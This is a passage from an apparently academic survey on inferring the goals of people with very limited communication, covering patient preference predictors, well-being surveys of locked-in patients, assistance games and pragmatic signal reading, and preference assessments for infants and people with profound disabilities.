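Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded with a version they call the P4 in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They proposed *fine-tuning* a language model, or training it further, on material by or about the individual, such as emails, health records, questionnaires and perhaps social media posts. They have yet to finish and test a detailed prototype. Critics objected that people curate what they post, that a model which cannot understand a patient's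 reasons cannot respect them, and that it might default to the most common view in its original training data.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that people also try to make an impression in formal care planning, that knowing whether a grandfather wants treatment is useful even if nobody knows why, and that predictors should be compared with surrogates, who are wrong a third of the time. Some patients have no surrogate. They regard falling back on the common view as a technical problem that testing will settle.

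*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if the patient's messages contain relevant evidence, people can read it directly, and if they don't, the model will produce something plausible but unsupported. The first objection is less serious than the second, because no family will read 20 years of email during an emergency. A system that found the relevant passages and quoted them with their dates would help the family without requiring them to trust a simulation.

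In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using these predictors, but they wanted to decide how to use them. Some worried that hospitals would use the predictors to deny expensive care.

These proposals are meant for people who have lost the capacity to decide. A locked-in adult usually still has that capacity, so a prediction is only a starting point, and a reliable answer from the person overrides it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgment begins by asking what the patient would have decided with capacity, and for a toddler, who has never had it, there is no definite answer to predict.

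### A language model's guess

An assistant can also ask a general language model what this person probably wants. *Language and Experience* (2025) credits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues with using language models as priors in a Bayesian system, where the model suggests likely goals and the system tests them against what the person does. This is sensible because the model has learned a lot from pretraining about what people in general want.

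Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues write in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* that earlier work suggests language models can predict the average patient's choices about 70 percent of the time, but that it is unclear whether they can predict how one patient differs from another.

The model may also ignore the few signals it gets, which is a worse fault for a principal with a narrow channel. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of a person's choices about who should receive a donated kidney. The examples produced little or no systematic improvement in the models' predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples predicted 82 percent of those other choices when the person had to pick someone, so the examples contained information that the language models failed to use.

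*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) shows a related failure in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. After seeing someone stack one block on another, the model gave every candidate goal the same score, on the grounds that the move could lead to many arrangements. But a move that fits many goals can still fit some better than others, and an assistant with only one observation needs that information. Newer models may well do better, but it still seems safer to use the language model to propose goals and a separate Bayesian calculation to update their probabilities, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did in their system.

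### How locked-in people rate their own lives

Outsiders tend to expect locked-in people to be miserable. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, write that doctors and carers may assume such patients will die anyway or would prefer to. The researchers asked members of a French patient association to rate their lives from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before they became locked in. Of the 65 people with usable answers, 47 (72 percent) rated their lives at zero or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

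The survey invited 168 people. Ninety-one replied, and the researchers excluded 26 of them for incomplete answers. If everyone who didn't reply or was excluded were unhappy, only 28 percent of those invited would be happy. If they were all happy, the figure would be 89 percent. The true figure is presumably well inside that range, but there are reasons to think 72 percent is too high. The excluded respondents were in more pain than those included. Respondents had to answer through helpers, which makes it harder to admit that life is bad. More than half of the respondents had recovered some speech and 70 percent some limb movement, while people who are completely locked in had no way of replying.

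Respondents who had been locked in for longer were happier, which may mean that people adapt or that unhappy people die sooner. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* cites a study in which 39 locked-in people answered questions in 2007 and again in 2013. Nearly three quarters reported a stable or better quality of life. This study can't rule out the second explanation either, because only survivors could answer twice.

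In *Quality of life and mental health in the locked-in-state* (Aust, Linse and colleagues, 2022), fifteen people with ALS who could still move their eyes answered questionnaires by eye-tracker, without a helper, while their partners separately estimated their answers. On average, the partners' estimates did not differ reliably from the patients' own ratings, contrary to the pattern of underestimation that Yoshiki and colleagues noted. But individual partners made large mistakes. On one questionnaire, eight guessed too low and six too high. The results also depended on the question. The patients' median rating was 66 out of 100 for the areas of life they cared about most, but only 4 out of 10 for their life as a whole.

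An assistant should therefore start by giving significant probability both to the person's life being good and to it being bad. If it assumed something in between, it would overestimate how well many people are doing and underestimate it for many others. It also can't infer which treatment someone wants from how happy they say they are, since only half of the happy respondents in Bruno and colleagues' study wanted resuscitation if their heart stopped.

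### The least dangerous assumption

Sometimes no source is good enough to show which assumption is more likely. Anne Donnellan, a special-education researcher, proposed in 1984 that teachers in this position should adopt the assumption that will do the least harm if it is wrong. She called this the criterion of the *least dangerous assumption*.

Suppose a nurse does not know whether a silent patient understands speech. Explaining each procedure to a patient who doesn't understand wastes a few minutes, but saying nothing to one who does means treating him like an object for months. If the second mistake is 20 times as bad as the first, the nurse should explain whenever the probability that the patient understands is above 1/21, or about 5 percent.

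Critics object that the criterion allows unfounded beliefs about ability. A helper who assumes hidden competence can blame the test every time the patient fails, and then mistake a message the helper produced for the patient's own words, as happened with facilitated communication.

The criticism is right about beliefs, but the nurse's rule only concerns what to do. Suppose the nurse starts out 95 percent sure that the patient understands. The patient then gets only five of ten yes-or-no questions right, over a channel that would be 90 percent accurate for someone who understood. If the alternative is that he is guessing, the probability that he understands falls to about 10 percent. The nurse should accept that figure and still go on explaining, because it is above the rule's 5 percent threshold. But it would be reckless to accept a yes from the same patient as consent to surgery. Choosing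 a high prior out of kindness confuses what to believe with what to do, and makes it harder for evidence to correct the nurse later.

The criterion works best when one mistake is plainly worse, as with pain. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49 percent of 51 participants reported pain, and most of those had not told clinical staff. An assistant that hears nothing about pain should ask. Resuscitation is much harder, because 58 percent of the people in Bruno and colleagues' survey did not want it. Treating someone against their will and letting someone die who wanted to live are both grave mistakes, and the patient should decide how to weigh them.

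### Leaving room for other goals and keeping a record

An assistant should keep some probability on goals it has not listed, whatever the source of its prior. Suppose the aide in the earlier example has listed four wishes and thinks the man most likely wants his head moved. The aide asks about all four over a channel that is 90 percent accurate and gets four refusals. Each refusal counts equally against one wish, so the probabilities don't change, and the aide's best guess is still the head. If the aide had kept 10 percent for "something else" and scaled down the rest, the four refusals would have raised that 10 percent to 50, a clear sign that the man's wish might not be on the list.

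*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a method called GOOD, which keeps a list of possible goals written in ordinary language. For each goal, a language model simulates a user who has that goal to estimate how likely they would be to say what the real user said. The method then updates each goal's probability, drops goals that no longer fit and adds new ones.

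The assistant should also record the source and date of each assumption, such as "dislikes visitors before noon (wife, March)". Otherwise it may count one opinion several times. Two independent reports that are each 70 percent reliable raise a 50 percent prior to 84 percent, but if the night nurse is only repeating what the wife said, the probability should rise only to 70 percent. The assistant should label official records too, because they can differ from what the patient wants. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in patients' files matched their expressed preferences only 30.2 percent of the time. An AI coding agent should likewise keep the rules its user wrote separate from habits it has inferred from approvals, since a user who approves nearly everything has revealed little about any one command.

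## Interpreting deliberate signals with assistance games

How much an assistant can learn from a signal depends on why the person sent it. Suppose a man who can move only his eyes looks at the window. If he thinks nobody is watching, he may just like the view. If he knows his aide is watching to learn what he needs, he would probably avoid looking at the window unless he wanted something done about it. The same look is much stronger evidence in the second case that he wants something done.

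Assistance games, in which both players share a reward that only the human knows, are a mathematical model of the second case.

### The formal game

An assistance game between a human and an assistant consists of:

- a set of states, which describe the world apart from the goal, such as whether the window is open
- a set of actions for the human, such as looking left or blinking
- a set of actions for the assistant, such as opening the window or waiting
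- a set of possible goals, written θ, of which only the human knows the true one
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after both players act
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ), which both players receive and which depends on the state, the two actions and the true goal
- a prior over goals and starting states, which both players know

Both players try to maximise the expected value of

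Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴬₜ; θ)

where t counts the turns and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards matter. The rules don't mention teaching or learning. Both pay off anyway, because the human earns more when the assistant knows the goal.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) calls this setting a hidden-goal Markov decision process. It treats the human as part of the environment, taking each action with a probability fixed by the state and the goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the human a player who can adapt to the assistant. Later work uses the same game to study when an assistant should let a person switch it off, and when it should ask a question instead of acting.

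An example from the 2016 paper shows why the human's ability to adapt matters. A person makes paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person can make two of either or one of each, while the robot can make 90 of either or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. But a robot that saw this would learn only that θ was below one half, and it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If it saw one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. The person should therefore make one of each, which loses 0.02 in value from their own work but gains 4.1 from the robot's.

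In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). Someone working alone would have reason to do so only when θ is exactly one half. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot did better after watching demonstrations designed to teach than after efficient ones.

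### Planning with a fixed model of the person

The assistant can simplify the game by fixing a model of the human, which gives the probability of each human action for each state and goal. It can then treat the human as part of the environment instead of as a second player. This turns the game into a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a planning problem in which one decision-maker cannot see part of the state, in this case the goal. The assistant starts from its prior over goals, updates it by Bayes' rule after each human action, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. It doesn't need to remember the history, since the current state and the posterior contain everything relevant.

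Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that even the full game, in which the human plays as well as possible, reduces to a POMDP. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed to solve it and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In the larger games that could then be solved, the human's best strategy was to teach, and the robot's was to interpret the human's actions as teaching.

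Exact planning still takes a great deal of computation. Fern and colleagues proved that their version of the problem is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable effect, so it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. In the cases used in the proof, the human's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

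They also found an easier version of the problem. Before each human action, the assistant offers to help with one particular action. If that action suits the goal, the human accepts and both gain a bonus of 1. Otherwise the human carries on alone and loses nothing. An assistant that looks only one step ahead misses, on average, at most as many bonuses as there are bits of entropy in the prior over goals. With the four evening wishes from the first section (1.75 bits), it would miss fewer than two on average. This guarantee doesn't extend to a paralysed man, because the human must be able to do the task alone when the help is wrong.

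Many assistants use a shortcut instead. They choose the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that are still possible, as though they were about to learn the true one. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares this with drawing one goal at random from the posterior and pursuing it. When the quickest route to the most likely goal would have put another goal out of reach, the expected-cost method kept both reachable. In one problem where the assistant had inferred the wrong goal, the expected-cost method failed, while the random method sometimes helped. Neither method gives an assistant any reason to ask a question, because the expected-cost method assumes the assistant is about to learn the true goal and the random method acts as though it already knows it.

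### Literal and pragmatic reading

A *literal* assistant interprets a signal as ordinary behaviour by someone pursuing a goal, while a *pragmatic* assistant interprets it as something the person chose in order to inform the assistant. *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*, an essay on an online forum, illustrates the difference with a game. Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to know which. She can send only one of three messages: "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe".

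If Bob reads the messages literally, "round" means the circle, "red" leaves the circle and the triangle equally likely, and the remark about the pipe doesn't help him. But Bob can also consider what else Alice could have said. She would have said "round" if she had the circle, so "red" must mean the triangle. She has a better message for each of the red objects, so the remark about the pipe must mean the square. If Alice sends the best message for each object and all three objects are equally likely, a literal Bob will guess right 61 percent of the time, while a pragmatic Bob will always guess right.

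The essay calls the assumption that someone chose their words in order to communicate a *communication prior*. Alice's game has only one way to give each object its own true message, but in larger games many codes can work equally well, and the players succeed only if they settle on the same one. The essay also acknowledges that people don't reliably think through several levels of what their words imply, so an AI would need a model of how people really communicate. The hope is that this model only has to be roughly right, because the AI could treat it as one more imperfect message about what its designers wanted.

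### When no signal can correct a literal assistant

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a game in which a literal reading leaves the person with no control. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and a robot take turns adding one more each. The person wants one of two shapes. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A correct block scores 1 and a wrong one −1.

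Let b be the robot's prior for the wide shape, and suppose the person places a block at the side. Someone who wanted the wide shape would always do this. Someone who wanted the tall shape, and gave no thought to the robot, would do it half the time. A literal robot therefore concludes that

P(wide | side) = b / [b + ½(1 − b)] = 2b / (1 + b).

The robot's probability for the wide shape cannot exceed this value, however rational it assumes the person to be. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. If b is 0.2, the ceiling is one third, so the robot still considers the tall shape more likely and places its own block on top. If the person starts with a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the tall shape and places its block at the side. The pair builds the tall shape either way whenever b is below one third, because the ceiling is then below one half.

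The ceiling exists because the informative move is also sensible for the other goal. Suppose the true goal has k equally good moves, and a rival goal has m, including all of those k. One of the k moves then multiplies the odds in favour of the true goal by at most m/k. In the block game this factor is 2, which is weaker evidence than a single answer over a channel that is right 70 percent of the time.

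A pragmatic robot escapes the ceiling by reasoning in steps. It first imagines a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes, and then a person who anticipates what that robot will do:

1. A person who wants the tall shape does best to place a block on top. This makes the literal robot certain, whereas a block at the side leaves it in some doubt and more likely to slip.
2. A person who wants the wide shape does best to place a block at the side, since a block on top would make the wide shape impossible.

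Each move now identifies one shape. When the pragmatic robot sees a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape approaches 1 as the person's assumed rationality increases, even if b was very small.

This argument depends on the imagined literal robot making occasional mistakes. If b is below one third and that robot never makes a mistake, it builds the tall shape whatever the person does. Neither kind of person then has a reason to prefer one move to the other, so the code never develops. If the robot makes mistakes only very rarely, the person has to respond to tiny differences in expected reward.

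### The conditions for certainty

The proof that one signal is enough applies only if each goal has its own signal, sending that signal has no downside for the person, and the person is almost perfectly rational. Principals with narrow channels often meet none of these conditions.

One yes-or-no answer cannot distinguish all four evening wishes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave multi-step games for future work.

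Signalling takes no extra effort in the block game because the tall shape can start with either block. But every movement takes effort for someone who is tired or in pain. The man with the unreliable thumb had to press twice to refuse, so a pragmatic assistant that took a single press as a carefully chosen yes would sometimes mistake being too tired to press again for consent.

Near-perfect rationality is the least realistic condition. Suppose b is 0.2 and the person sends the wrong signal 10 percent of the time, whichever shape they want. A block at the side should then raise the belief in the wide shape to

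(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.69.

If the person sends the wrong signal 20 percent of the time, the resulting belief is 0.5, which favours neither shape. Errors in the channel have the same effect. With the implant that was right in 86.6 percent of practice trials, even a person who never sends the wrong signal would raise the belief to only 0.62. A one-year-old who puts a block wherever it will fit is not signalling, and a robot that treats the placement as a signal will be certain without good reason.

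An assistant can try to learn the person's habits along with their goal. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that gives advice without knowing the person's goal or biases, and has to infer both from what they do. This is a more realistic model of an erratic principal, but the assistant has to learn more from the same few signals. A patient who says yes to everything out of habit gives the same answers as one who wants everything on offer. The assistant can tell them apart only by asking a question when it already knows the true answer is no.

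### Which mistake is safer?

An assistant often can't know whether a person is trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, therefore compared the mistake of interpreting a teacher literally with the mistake of interpreting someone who isn't teaching as if they were. They proved that the second mistake can never lead to a better outcome than the first.

For example, the table shows how often the pair in the block game builds the right shape when people want the wide one 20 percent of the time and the robot knows this.

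| | Person ignores the robot | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80 percent of the time. The pragmatic robot is always right with a teacher. But when a person who ignores the robot wants the tall shape, they start at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then ruins the shape.

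The general proof takes three steps and applies to any game with a shared reward. With a teacher, the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because it is by definition the best response to teaching. With a literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as someone who ignores the robot, since otherwise they would have no reason to teach. With someone who ignores the robot, the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one, because it is the best response to that behaviour. The four pairings therefore always rank in this order:

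pragmatic robot with teacher ≥ literal robot with teacher ≥ literal robot with non-teacher ≥ pragmatic robot with non-teacher.

Despite this ranking, pragmatic reading can be the better policy overall. In the block game, the pragmatic robot does better if more than half of the people teach, since its success rate then exceeds 80 percent. How often and how well people actually teach is an empirical question.

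Milli and Dragan looked for an answer in an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. The participants moved through small grids of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, which gave eight possible sets of rules. Some participants only collected points. Others knew that a learner would see their path, and that they would also earn whatever the learner later scored. A literal program and a pragmatic program then estimated the rules from the paths.

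The pragmatic program did significantly worse with the people who were not teaching than the literal program did with those who were. More surprisingly, the literal program was also slightly better with the people who were trying to teach, although not significantly so. Only 70 percent of these would-be teachers fitted the teaching model better than the literal one, but this explains only part of the result. When the researchers simulated a population in which 70 percent taught, the pragmatic program's accuracy fell to 90 percent, which would still have beaten the literal program. The real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody anticipated.

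A blend of the teaching and literal models predicted the teachers' moves far better than either model alone, but a robot that used it inferred the rules no more accurately. A model can improve its predictions mainly on signals whose meaning was already obvious while getting worse on the ambiguous ones, which are the signals that matter for inference. An assistant's designer should therefore test how often the assistant identifies the right goal, not just how well it predicts the user's next signal.

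Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what people do, even if its model of them is inaccurate, which gives them more control over the outcome. In the block game, a person who knows the code can get either shape from the pragmatic robot, but nobody can get the wide shape from the literal robot if the prior for that shape is below one third.

The reply is persuasive for someone who can learn the code, but a robot that responds more strongly to signals also responds more strongly to accidental ones. The paper also offers no evidence from human users, since all its tests are calculations in the block game. A locked-in adult who will use the same assistant for years has time to learn what each signal does, and would lose a great deal if no signal could change the assistant's decision. These reasons apply less to a toddler. One reasonable compromise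 is to start with the literal reading and switch once practice questions show that the person uses the code reliably enough to outweigh the prior.

### Building houses from few instructions

The block game has only two goals, while the game in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) has over 10⁴⁰⁰. It is set in a version of Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. The human sees a transparent blueprint of a house, but the assistant sees only the blocks already in place and what the human does. Both players gain a point for every correct action on a block and lose one for every incorrect action.

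Singling out one of 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely houses takes about 1,330 bits, or more than four hours at the implant speller's average rate. But some houses are far more likely than others. Real houses have level floors, straight walls and matching roofs, so an assistant that has seen many of them can infer a lot from a few blocks. Some work, such as digging out the foundation, requires hardly any knowledge of the design.

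A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm failed at this game. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to place almost none. Laidlaw and colleagues solved the problem by separating prediction from action. Their neural network estimates which type of block belongs at each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure then uses these estimates to simulate the consequences of possible moves, as a chess program does.

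The assistant also needed a model of the human to train with. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people, half of them alone and half with an experienced player helping. They trained a network to imitate these people and combined it with a planner, and the resulting model built about as fast as they did. They also tried models of a nearly ideal builder, who maximises the reward. These built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. A few hours of recordings from real people were thus more useful than assuming that people act rationally. This is encouraging for a principal who is far from typical, since many carers could record 18 sessions with one patient.

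In simulation, the human model needed 245 block actions to build a house alone and 179 with the assistant, a drop of 27 percent. The assistant built about 26 percent of the house. Two assistants trained by imitation, roughly as companies first train chatbots and code-completion tools, saved only four or five actions.

The researchers then tested the assistant with 16 people. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times, in varying order: alone, with an imitation-trained assistant, with the new assistant and with a human expert. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, the new assistant's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone.

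This is good evidence that an assistance game can work with an enormous number of goals, but not that a few bits are enough. The human still did most of the building, and each of the 179 actions could convey several bits, because it specified both a place and what to do there. A locked-in principal would need an assistant that did nearly everything. For such a person, the most promising result is how the assistant handled corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others itself. One signal settled many decisions because the assistant had learned that the blocks in a wall go together.

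### Learning a code over many rounds

Two people who spend years together can learn each other's signals by trial and error instead of by reasoning alone. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how well a human and an assistant can learn this way.

Their game lasts T rounds. In each round the human has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and sends a signal. The assistant sees the signal but not the preference, and then acts. Both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The benchmark is the best fixed code in hindsight. A code consists of a rule for choosing the human's signal based on the preference and a rule for choosing the assistant's action based on the signal. *Assistance regret* is the total reward the best code would have earned minus the total the players earned.

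The researchers give learning rules for both players that run in a reasonable time. With these rules, the players' total over T rounds is at least (1 − 1/e), or about 63 percent, of the benchmark, minus a shortfall. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this shortfall is of order T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks like 1/T^(1/4) and is a tenth of a point after 10,000 rounds.

The 63 percent comes from a classic problem called *maximum coverage*, which is to choose k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many items as possible. Suppose a patient has six equally likely wishes and two signals, and the aide must assign one routine to each signal. The aide knows three routines. The first satisfies wishes 1, 2 and 3, the second 4, 5 and 6, and the third 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the aide starts with the most useful routine, the third, then either of the others adds only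 one more wish, for a total of five. The best choice is the first two routines, which cover all six.

This greedy method can fall short of the best possible total, but it always achieves at least 63 percent of it. With k signals, each new choice closes at least 1/k of the aide's remaining gap to that total. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37 percent. In 1998, Uriel Feige proved that doing better in every case is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that any maximum-coverage problem can be rewritten as an assistance game, with items as preferences, sets as the assistant's actions and k as the number of signals. A fast learning rule with a better guarantee than 63 percent would therefore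 imply that RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

This limit hardly matters when the person has only two signals, yes and no. If the assistant has 20 possible actions, there are 20², or 400, ways to assign an action to each signal, and a computer can check them all. The problem becomes hard when the person combines answers into longer messages. Six yes-or-no answers make 64 different signals, and there are about 10⁸³ ways to assign an action to each.

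The assumption that the assistant learns the exact reward after every round is more troubling when the principal has a narrow channel. In practice, a carer would have to find out from the patient how well the last action went, and a rating on a fine scale could take more bits than the original request. The theory therefore assumes a second channel that may not exist.

The guarantee also holds only if preferences do not depend on what the players did earlier. This condition fails for a man who wants quiet because he has just had three hours of radio. In the worst case, an opponent who chooses the preferences after seeing how the players have behaved can permanently prevent learning. With three preferences and two signals, the players then lose at least a sixth of a point per round on average, however long they play. Ordinary changes of mood are not chosen to defeat the players, but the 63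 percent guarantee does not cover them either.

Learning is much faster if the players agree on part of the code beforehand. In one version of the method, they share a dictionary that translates sequences of human signals into complete sets of instructions for the assistant. When the human wants the assistant to behave differently, they can signal the new instructions instead of waiting for it to discover them by trial and error. This reduces the shortfall after 10,000 rounds from about a tenth of a point per round to about a hundredth, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Clinicians get a similar advantage by first agreeing with the patient on signals for yes and no.

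## Interpreting people who share no code with the assistant

Some people cannot agree on a signal for yes. An infant doesn't yet understand the question, and an adult with a profound intellectual disability may never learn to use words or signs, even after years of teaching. An assistant can still learn from what such a person reaches for, pushes away or keeps looking at. But it can't ask whether it has understood, so it has to act on a guess and watch how the person reacts.

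### How infants repair a failed message

Lunch in a highchair is a good setting for studying how people interpret someone who shares no code with them, because an infant can see many things but reach few of them. Golinkoff followed infants and their mothers over time and distinguished three kinds of episode. In an immediate success, the mother understood the first signal. In a missed attempt, she didn't pick up on it. In a negotiation, the two worked on a failed signal until they succeeded or the episode ended. For example, an infant might reach towards the worktop, push away the cup the mother offers, reach again with a louder cry, and go quiet when she picks up the banana.

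Shatz and O'Reilly objected in 1990 that infants may only be using their mothers as tools to get things, and Golinkoff defended the original interpretation in *When is communication a ‘meeting of minds’?* An experiment by Grosse and colleagues, which Mucchetti (2013) describes in *Communication Growth in Minimally Verbal Children with Autism*, bears on the dispute. Children as young as 18 months asked an adult for a toy. Sometimes the adult said "you want the ball" to a child who had asked for the duck, then handed over the duck as if by accident. The children corrected the adult more often than when the adult had understood, although they got the duck both times. A child who cared only about getting the toy would have had no reason to say anything more, though the children may just have disliked hearing the wrong name.

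Whichever explanation is right, the children could correct the adult only because the adult had said the guess aloud. A robot that silently fetched the duck would have given them nothing to correct, and would have kept interpreting the word as "ball". An assistant for a young child should therefore name or hold up the object it thinks the child wants before it acts.

Toddlers also seem to adjust their signals to what the listener believes. In *Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points*, 18-month-olds helped a partner find an object in one of two containers. They pointed at the right container more often when the partner had outdated information about the object's location than when the partner had none. A partner with no information will choose correctly half the time, while a misinformed one will always choose wrongly, so pointing improves the misinformed partner's chances twice as much.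 The comparison comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that a pragmatic reading is sometimes right even for a child who can barely talk.

Other children seldom repair their messages. Mucchetti studied 42 autistic children aged five to eight who used fewer than 20 spontaneous words, coding their play with a trained adult at up to seven points over six months. Only 55 percent repaired a failed message at least once, although most of the repairs worked. Some of the rest may have had few failures to repair, since the adults were trained to respond to the children. In an earlier study that Mucchetti reviews, two autistic children repaired 70 percent of their failed attempts during a session scripted to make them fail. In another, six preschoolers tended to repeat a signal or replace it with a different one, and seldom added to it. An assistant that has guessed wrongly may therefore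 see the same gesture again, or nothing, and should not take a lack of protest as agreement.

Some signals have no goal behind them. *Beyond mechanistic interaction* presents a transcript of a mother changing her baby. The baby makes a sound and wiggles his legs, and the mother stops and asks "what?" in German. After a pause she asks again, they both begin to smile, and she puts his trousers on. She never finds out what the sound meant, and it may have expressed only a wish for her attention. An assistant that treated every such sound as a request for an object would be a poor companion.

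### What a rejection tells the adult

Suppose the mother in the highchair example thinks there is a 60 percent chance that her infant wants the cup, 25 percent the banana and 15 percent the spoon. If she offers the cup and can't read the infant's reaction, she will be right 60 percent of the time. If the infant reliably pushes away anything unwanted, she can offer the banana when the cup is rejected, and will succeed within two offers 85 percent of the time. Rejecting the cup carries 1.3 bits (−log₂ 0.4), while accepting it carries 0.7 (−log₂ 0.6), because she thought acceptance was more likely.

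Real infants are less reliable, and they probably accept things they don't want more often than they reject things they do. An infant who wanted the banana may well take the cup, since a cup is fun too. If this happens four times in ten, and the infant pushes away a wanted cup only one time in ten, then by Bayes' rule an acceptance raises the probability that the infant wanted the cup from 60 to 77 percent, and a rejection lowers it to 20 percent. The rejection shifts the mother's belief much further, even though she and the infant never agreed on a signal for no.

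An adult learns less from a rejection when they have little idea what the child wants. If 20 things are equally likely, pushing one away rules out only that one, which gives the adult 0.07 bits of information. The adult may also not know what the child is rejecting. A child who turns away from a spoonful of soup may be full, find it too hot or dislike the spoon. The adult can find out by changing one thing at a time, such as letting the soup cool and offering it again with the same spoon.

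### Measuring preferences by offering choices

Infants' negotiations depend on a patient adult and a persistent child. *Preference assessment* uses a fixed routine instead. Behaviour analysts developed it to find rewards to use in teaching people with severe and profound disabilities, who often couldn't say what they liked.

The first widely used preference assessment, from 1985, offered 16 items one at a time, including a mirror, juice, a fan, an ice pack and a hug. Observers recorded whether the person reached for the item, smiled at it, handled it or consumed it. An item counted as highly preferred if the person approached it on more than 80 percent of its presentations. These items tended to work as rewards afterwards. But if a person reaches for whatever appears, every item will count as highly preferred.

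Wayne Fisher and colleagues dealt with this by offering two items at once, in *A Comparison of Two Approaches for Identifying Reinforcers* (1992). Fisher, Piazza and colleagues (1996) give the routine in *Integrating Caregiver Report With a Systematic Choice Assessment to Enhance Reinforcer Identification*:

1. The therapist places two items 0.7 metres apart, about 0.7 metres in front of the person.
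2. If the person moves towards one of them within five seconds, they get it for five seconds and the therapist removes the other. Turning the head or eyes towards an item is enough.
3. If the person goes for both at once, the therapist blocks the attempt.
4. If the person does nothing, the therapist lets them try each item and then offers the pair again. If they still do nothing, the therapist moves on to the next pair.
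5. Once every item has met every other item, the therapist ranks them by how often the person chose them.

A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so eight items make 28 pairs and 16 make 120. The 16-item version took about an hour. At the same pace, eight items would take about 14 minutes.

This is more than a perfectly consistent person would need. Eight items have 40,320 possible orders, so a complete ranking contains 15.3 bits, and a knockout tournament would find the favourite in seven pairs. The extra pairs make it less likely that an item will look like the favourite by chance. If someone always takes the item on the left, and the therapist assigns the sides at random, one of the eight items will win all seven of its pairs in one assessment out of 16. With 16 items, one would win all its pairs this way in one assessment out of 2,048. A therapist who uses eight items should therefore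 repeat the assessment before relying on a clear winner.

In a third method, the therapist lays out all the items together. The person picks one, the therapist takes it away, and the person picks again from the rest. Seven choices rank eight items. If the therapist puts the chosen item back instead, the person may choose the same favourite every time, and the other items will look worthless. Researchers who compared the two versions found that some items people never chose when the chosen item was put back still worked as rewards. But with any array, the person has to compare many things at once, which some people with profound disabilities cannot do.

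The strength of all these methods is that observers have to interpret very little. In Fisher and colleagues' study, two observers agreed 98 percent of the time on whether a child had approached an item. In the home-video study described earlier, coders had to judge what toddlers intended, and they agreed 85 percent of the time.

### Do measured preferences predict behaviour?

A person who picks juice over a mirror may still do nothing to get juice. Researchers test this by letting the person earn the item. Fisher and colleagues did this with five children and teenagers, none of whom could reliably say what they wanted. Three chose between two chairs, each giving access to a different item for as long as they sat there. The other two resisted sitting, so they stood in squares taped on the floor. Observers timed how long each person stayed in each place, first with nothing on offer, then with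 the two items, and then through both conditions again.

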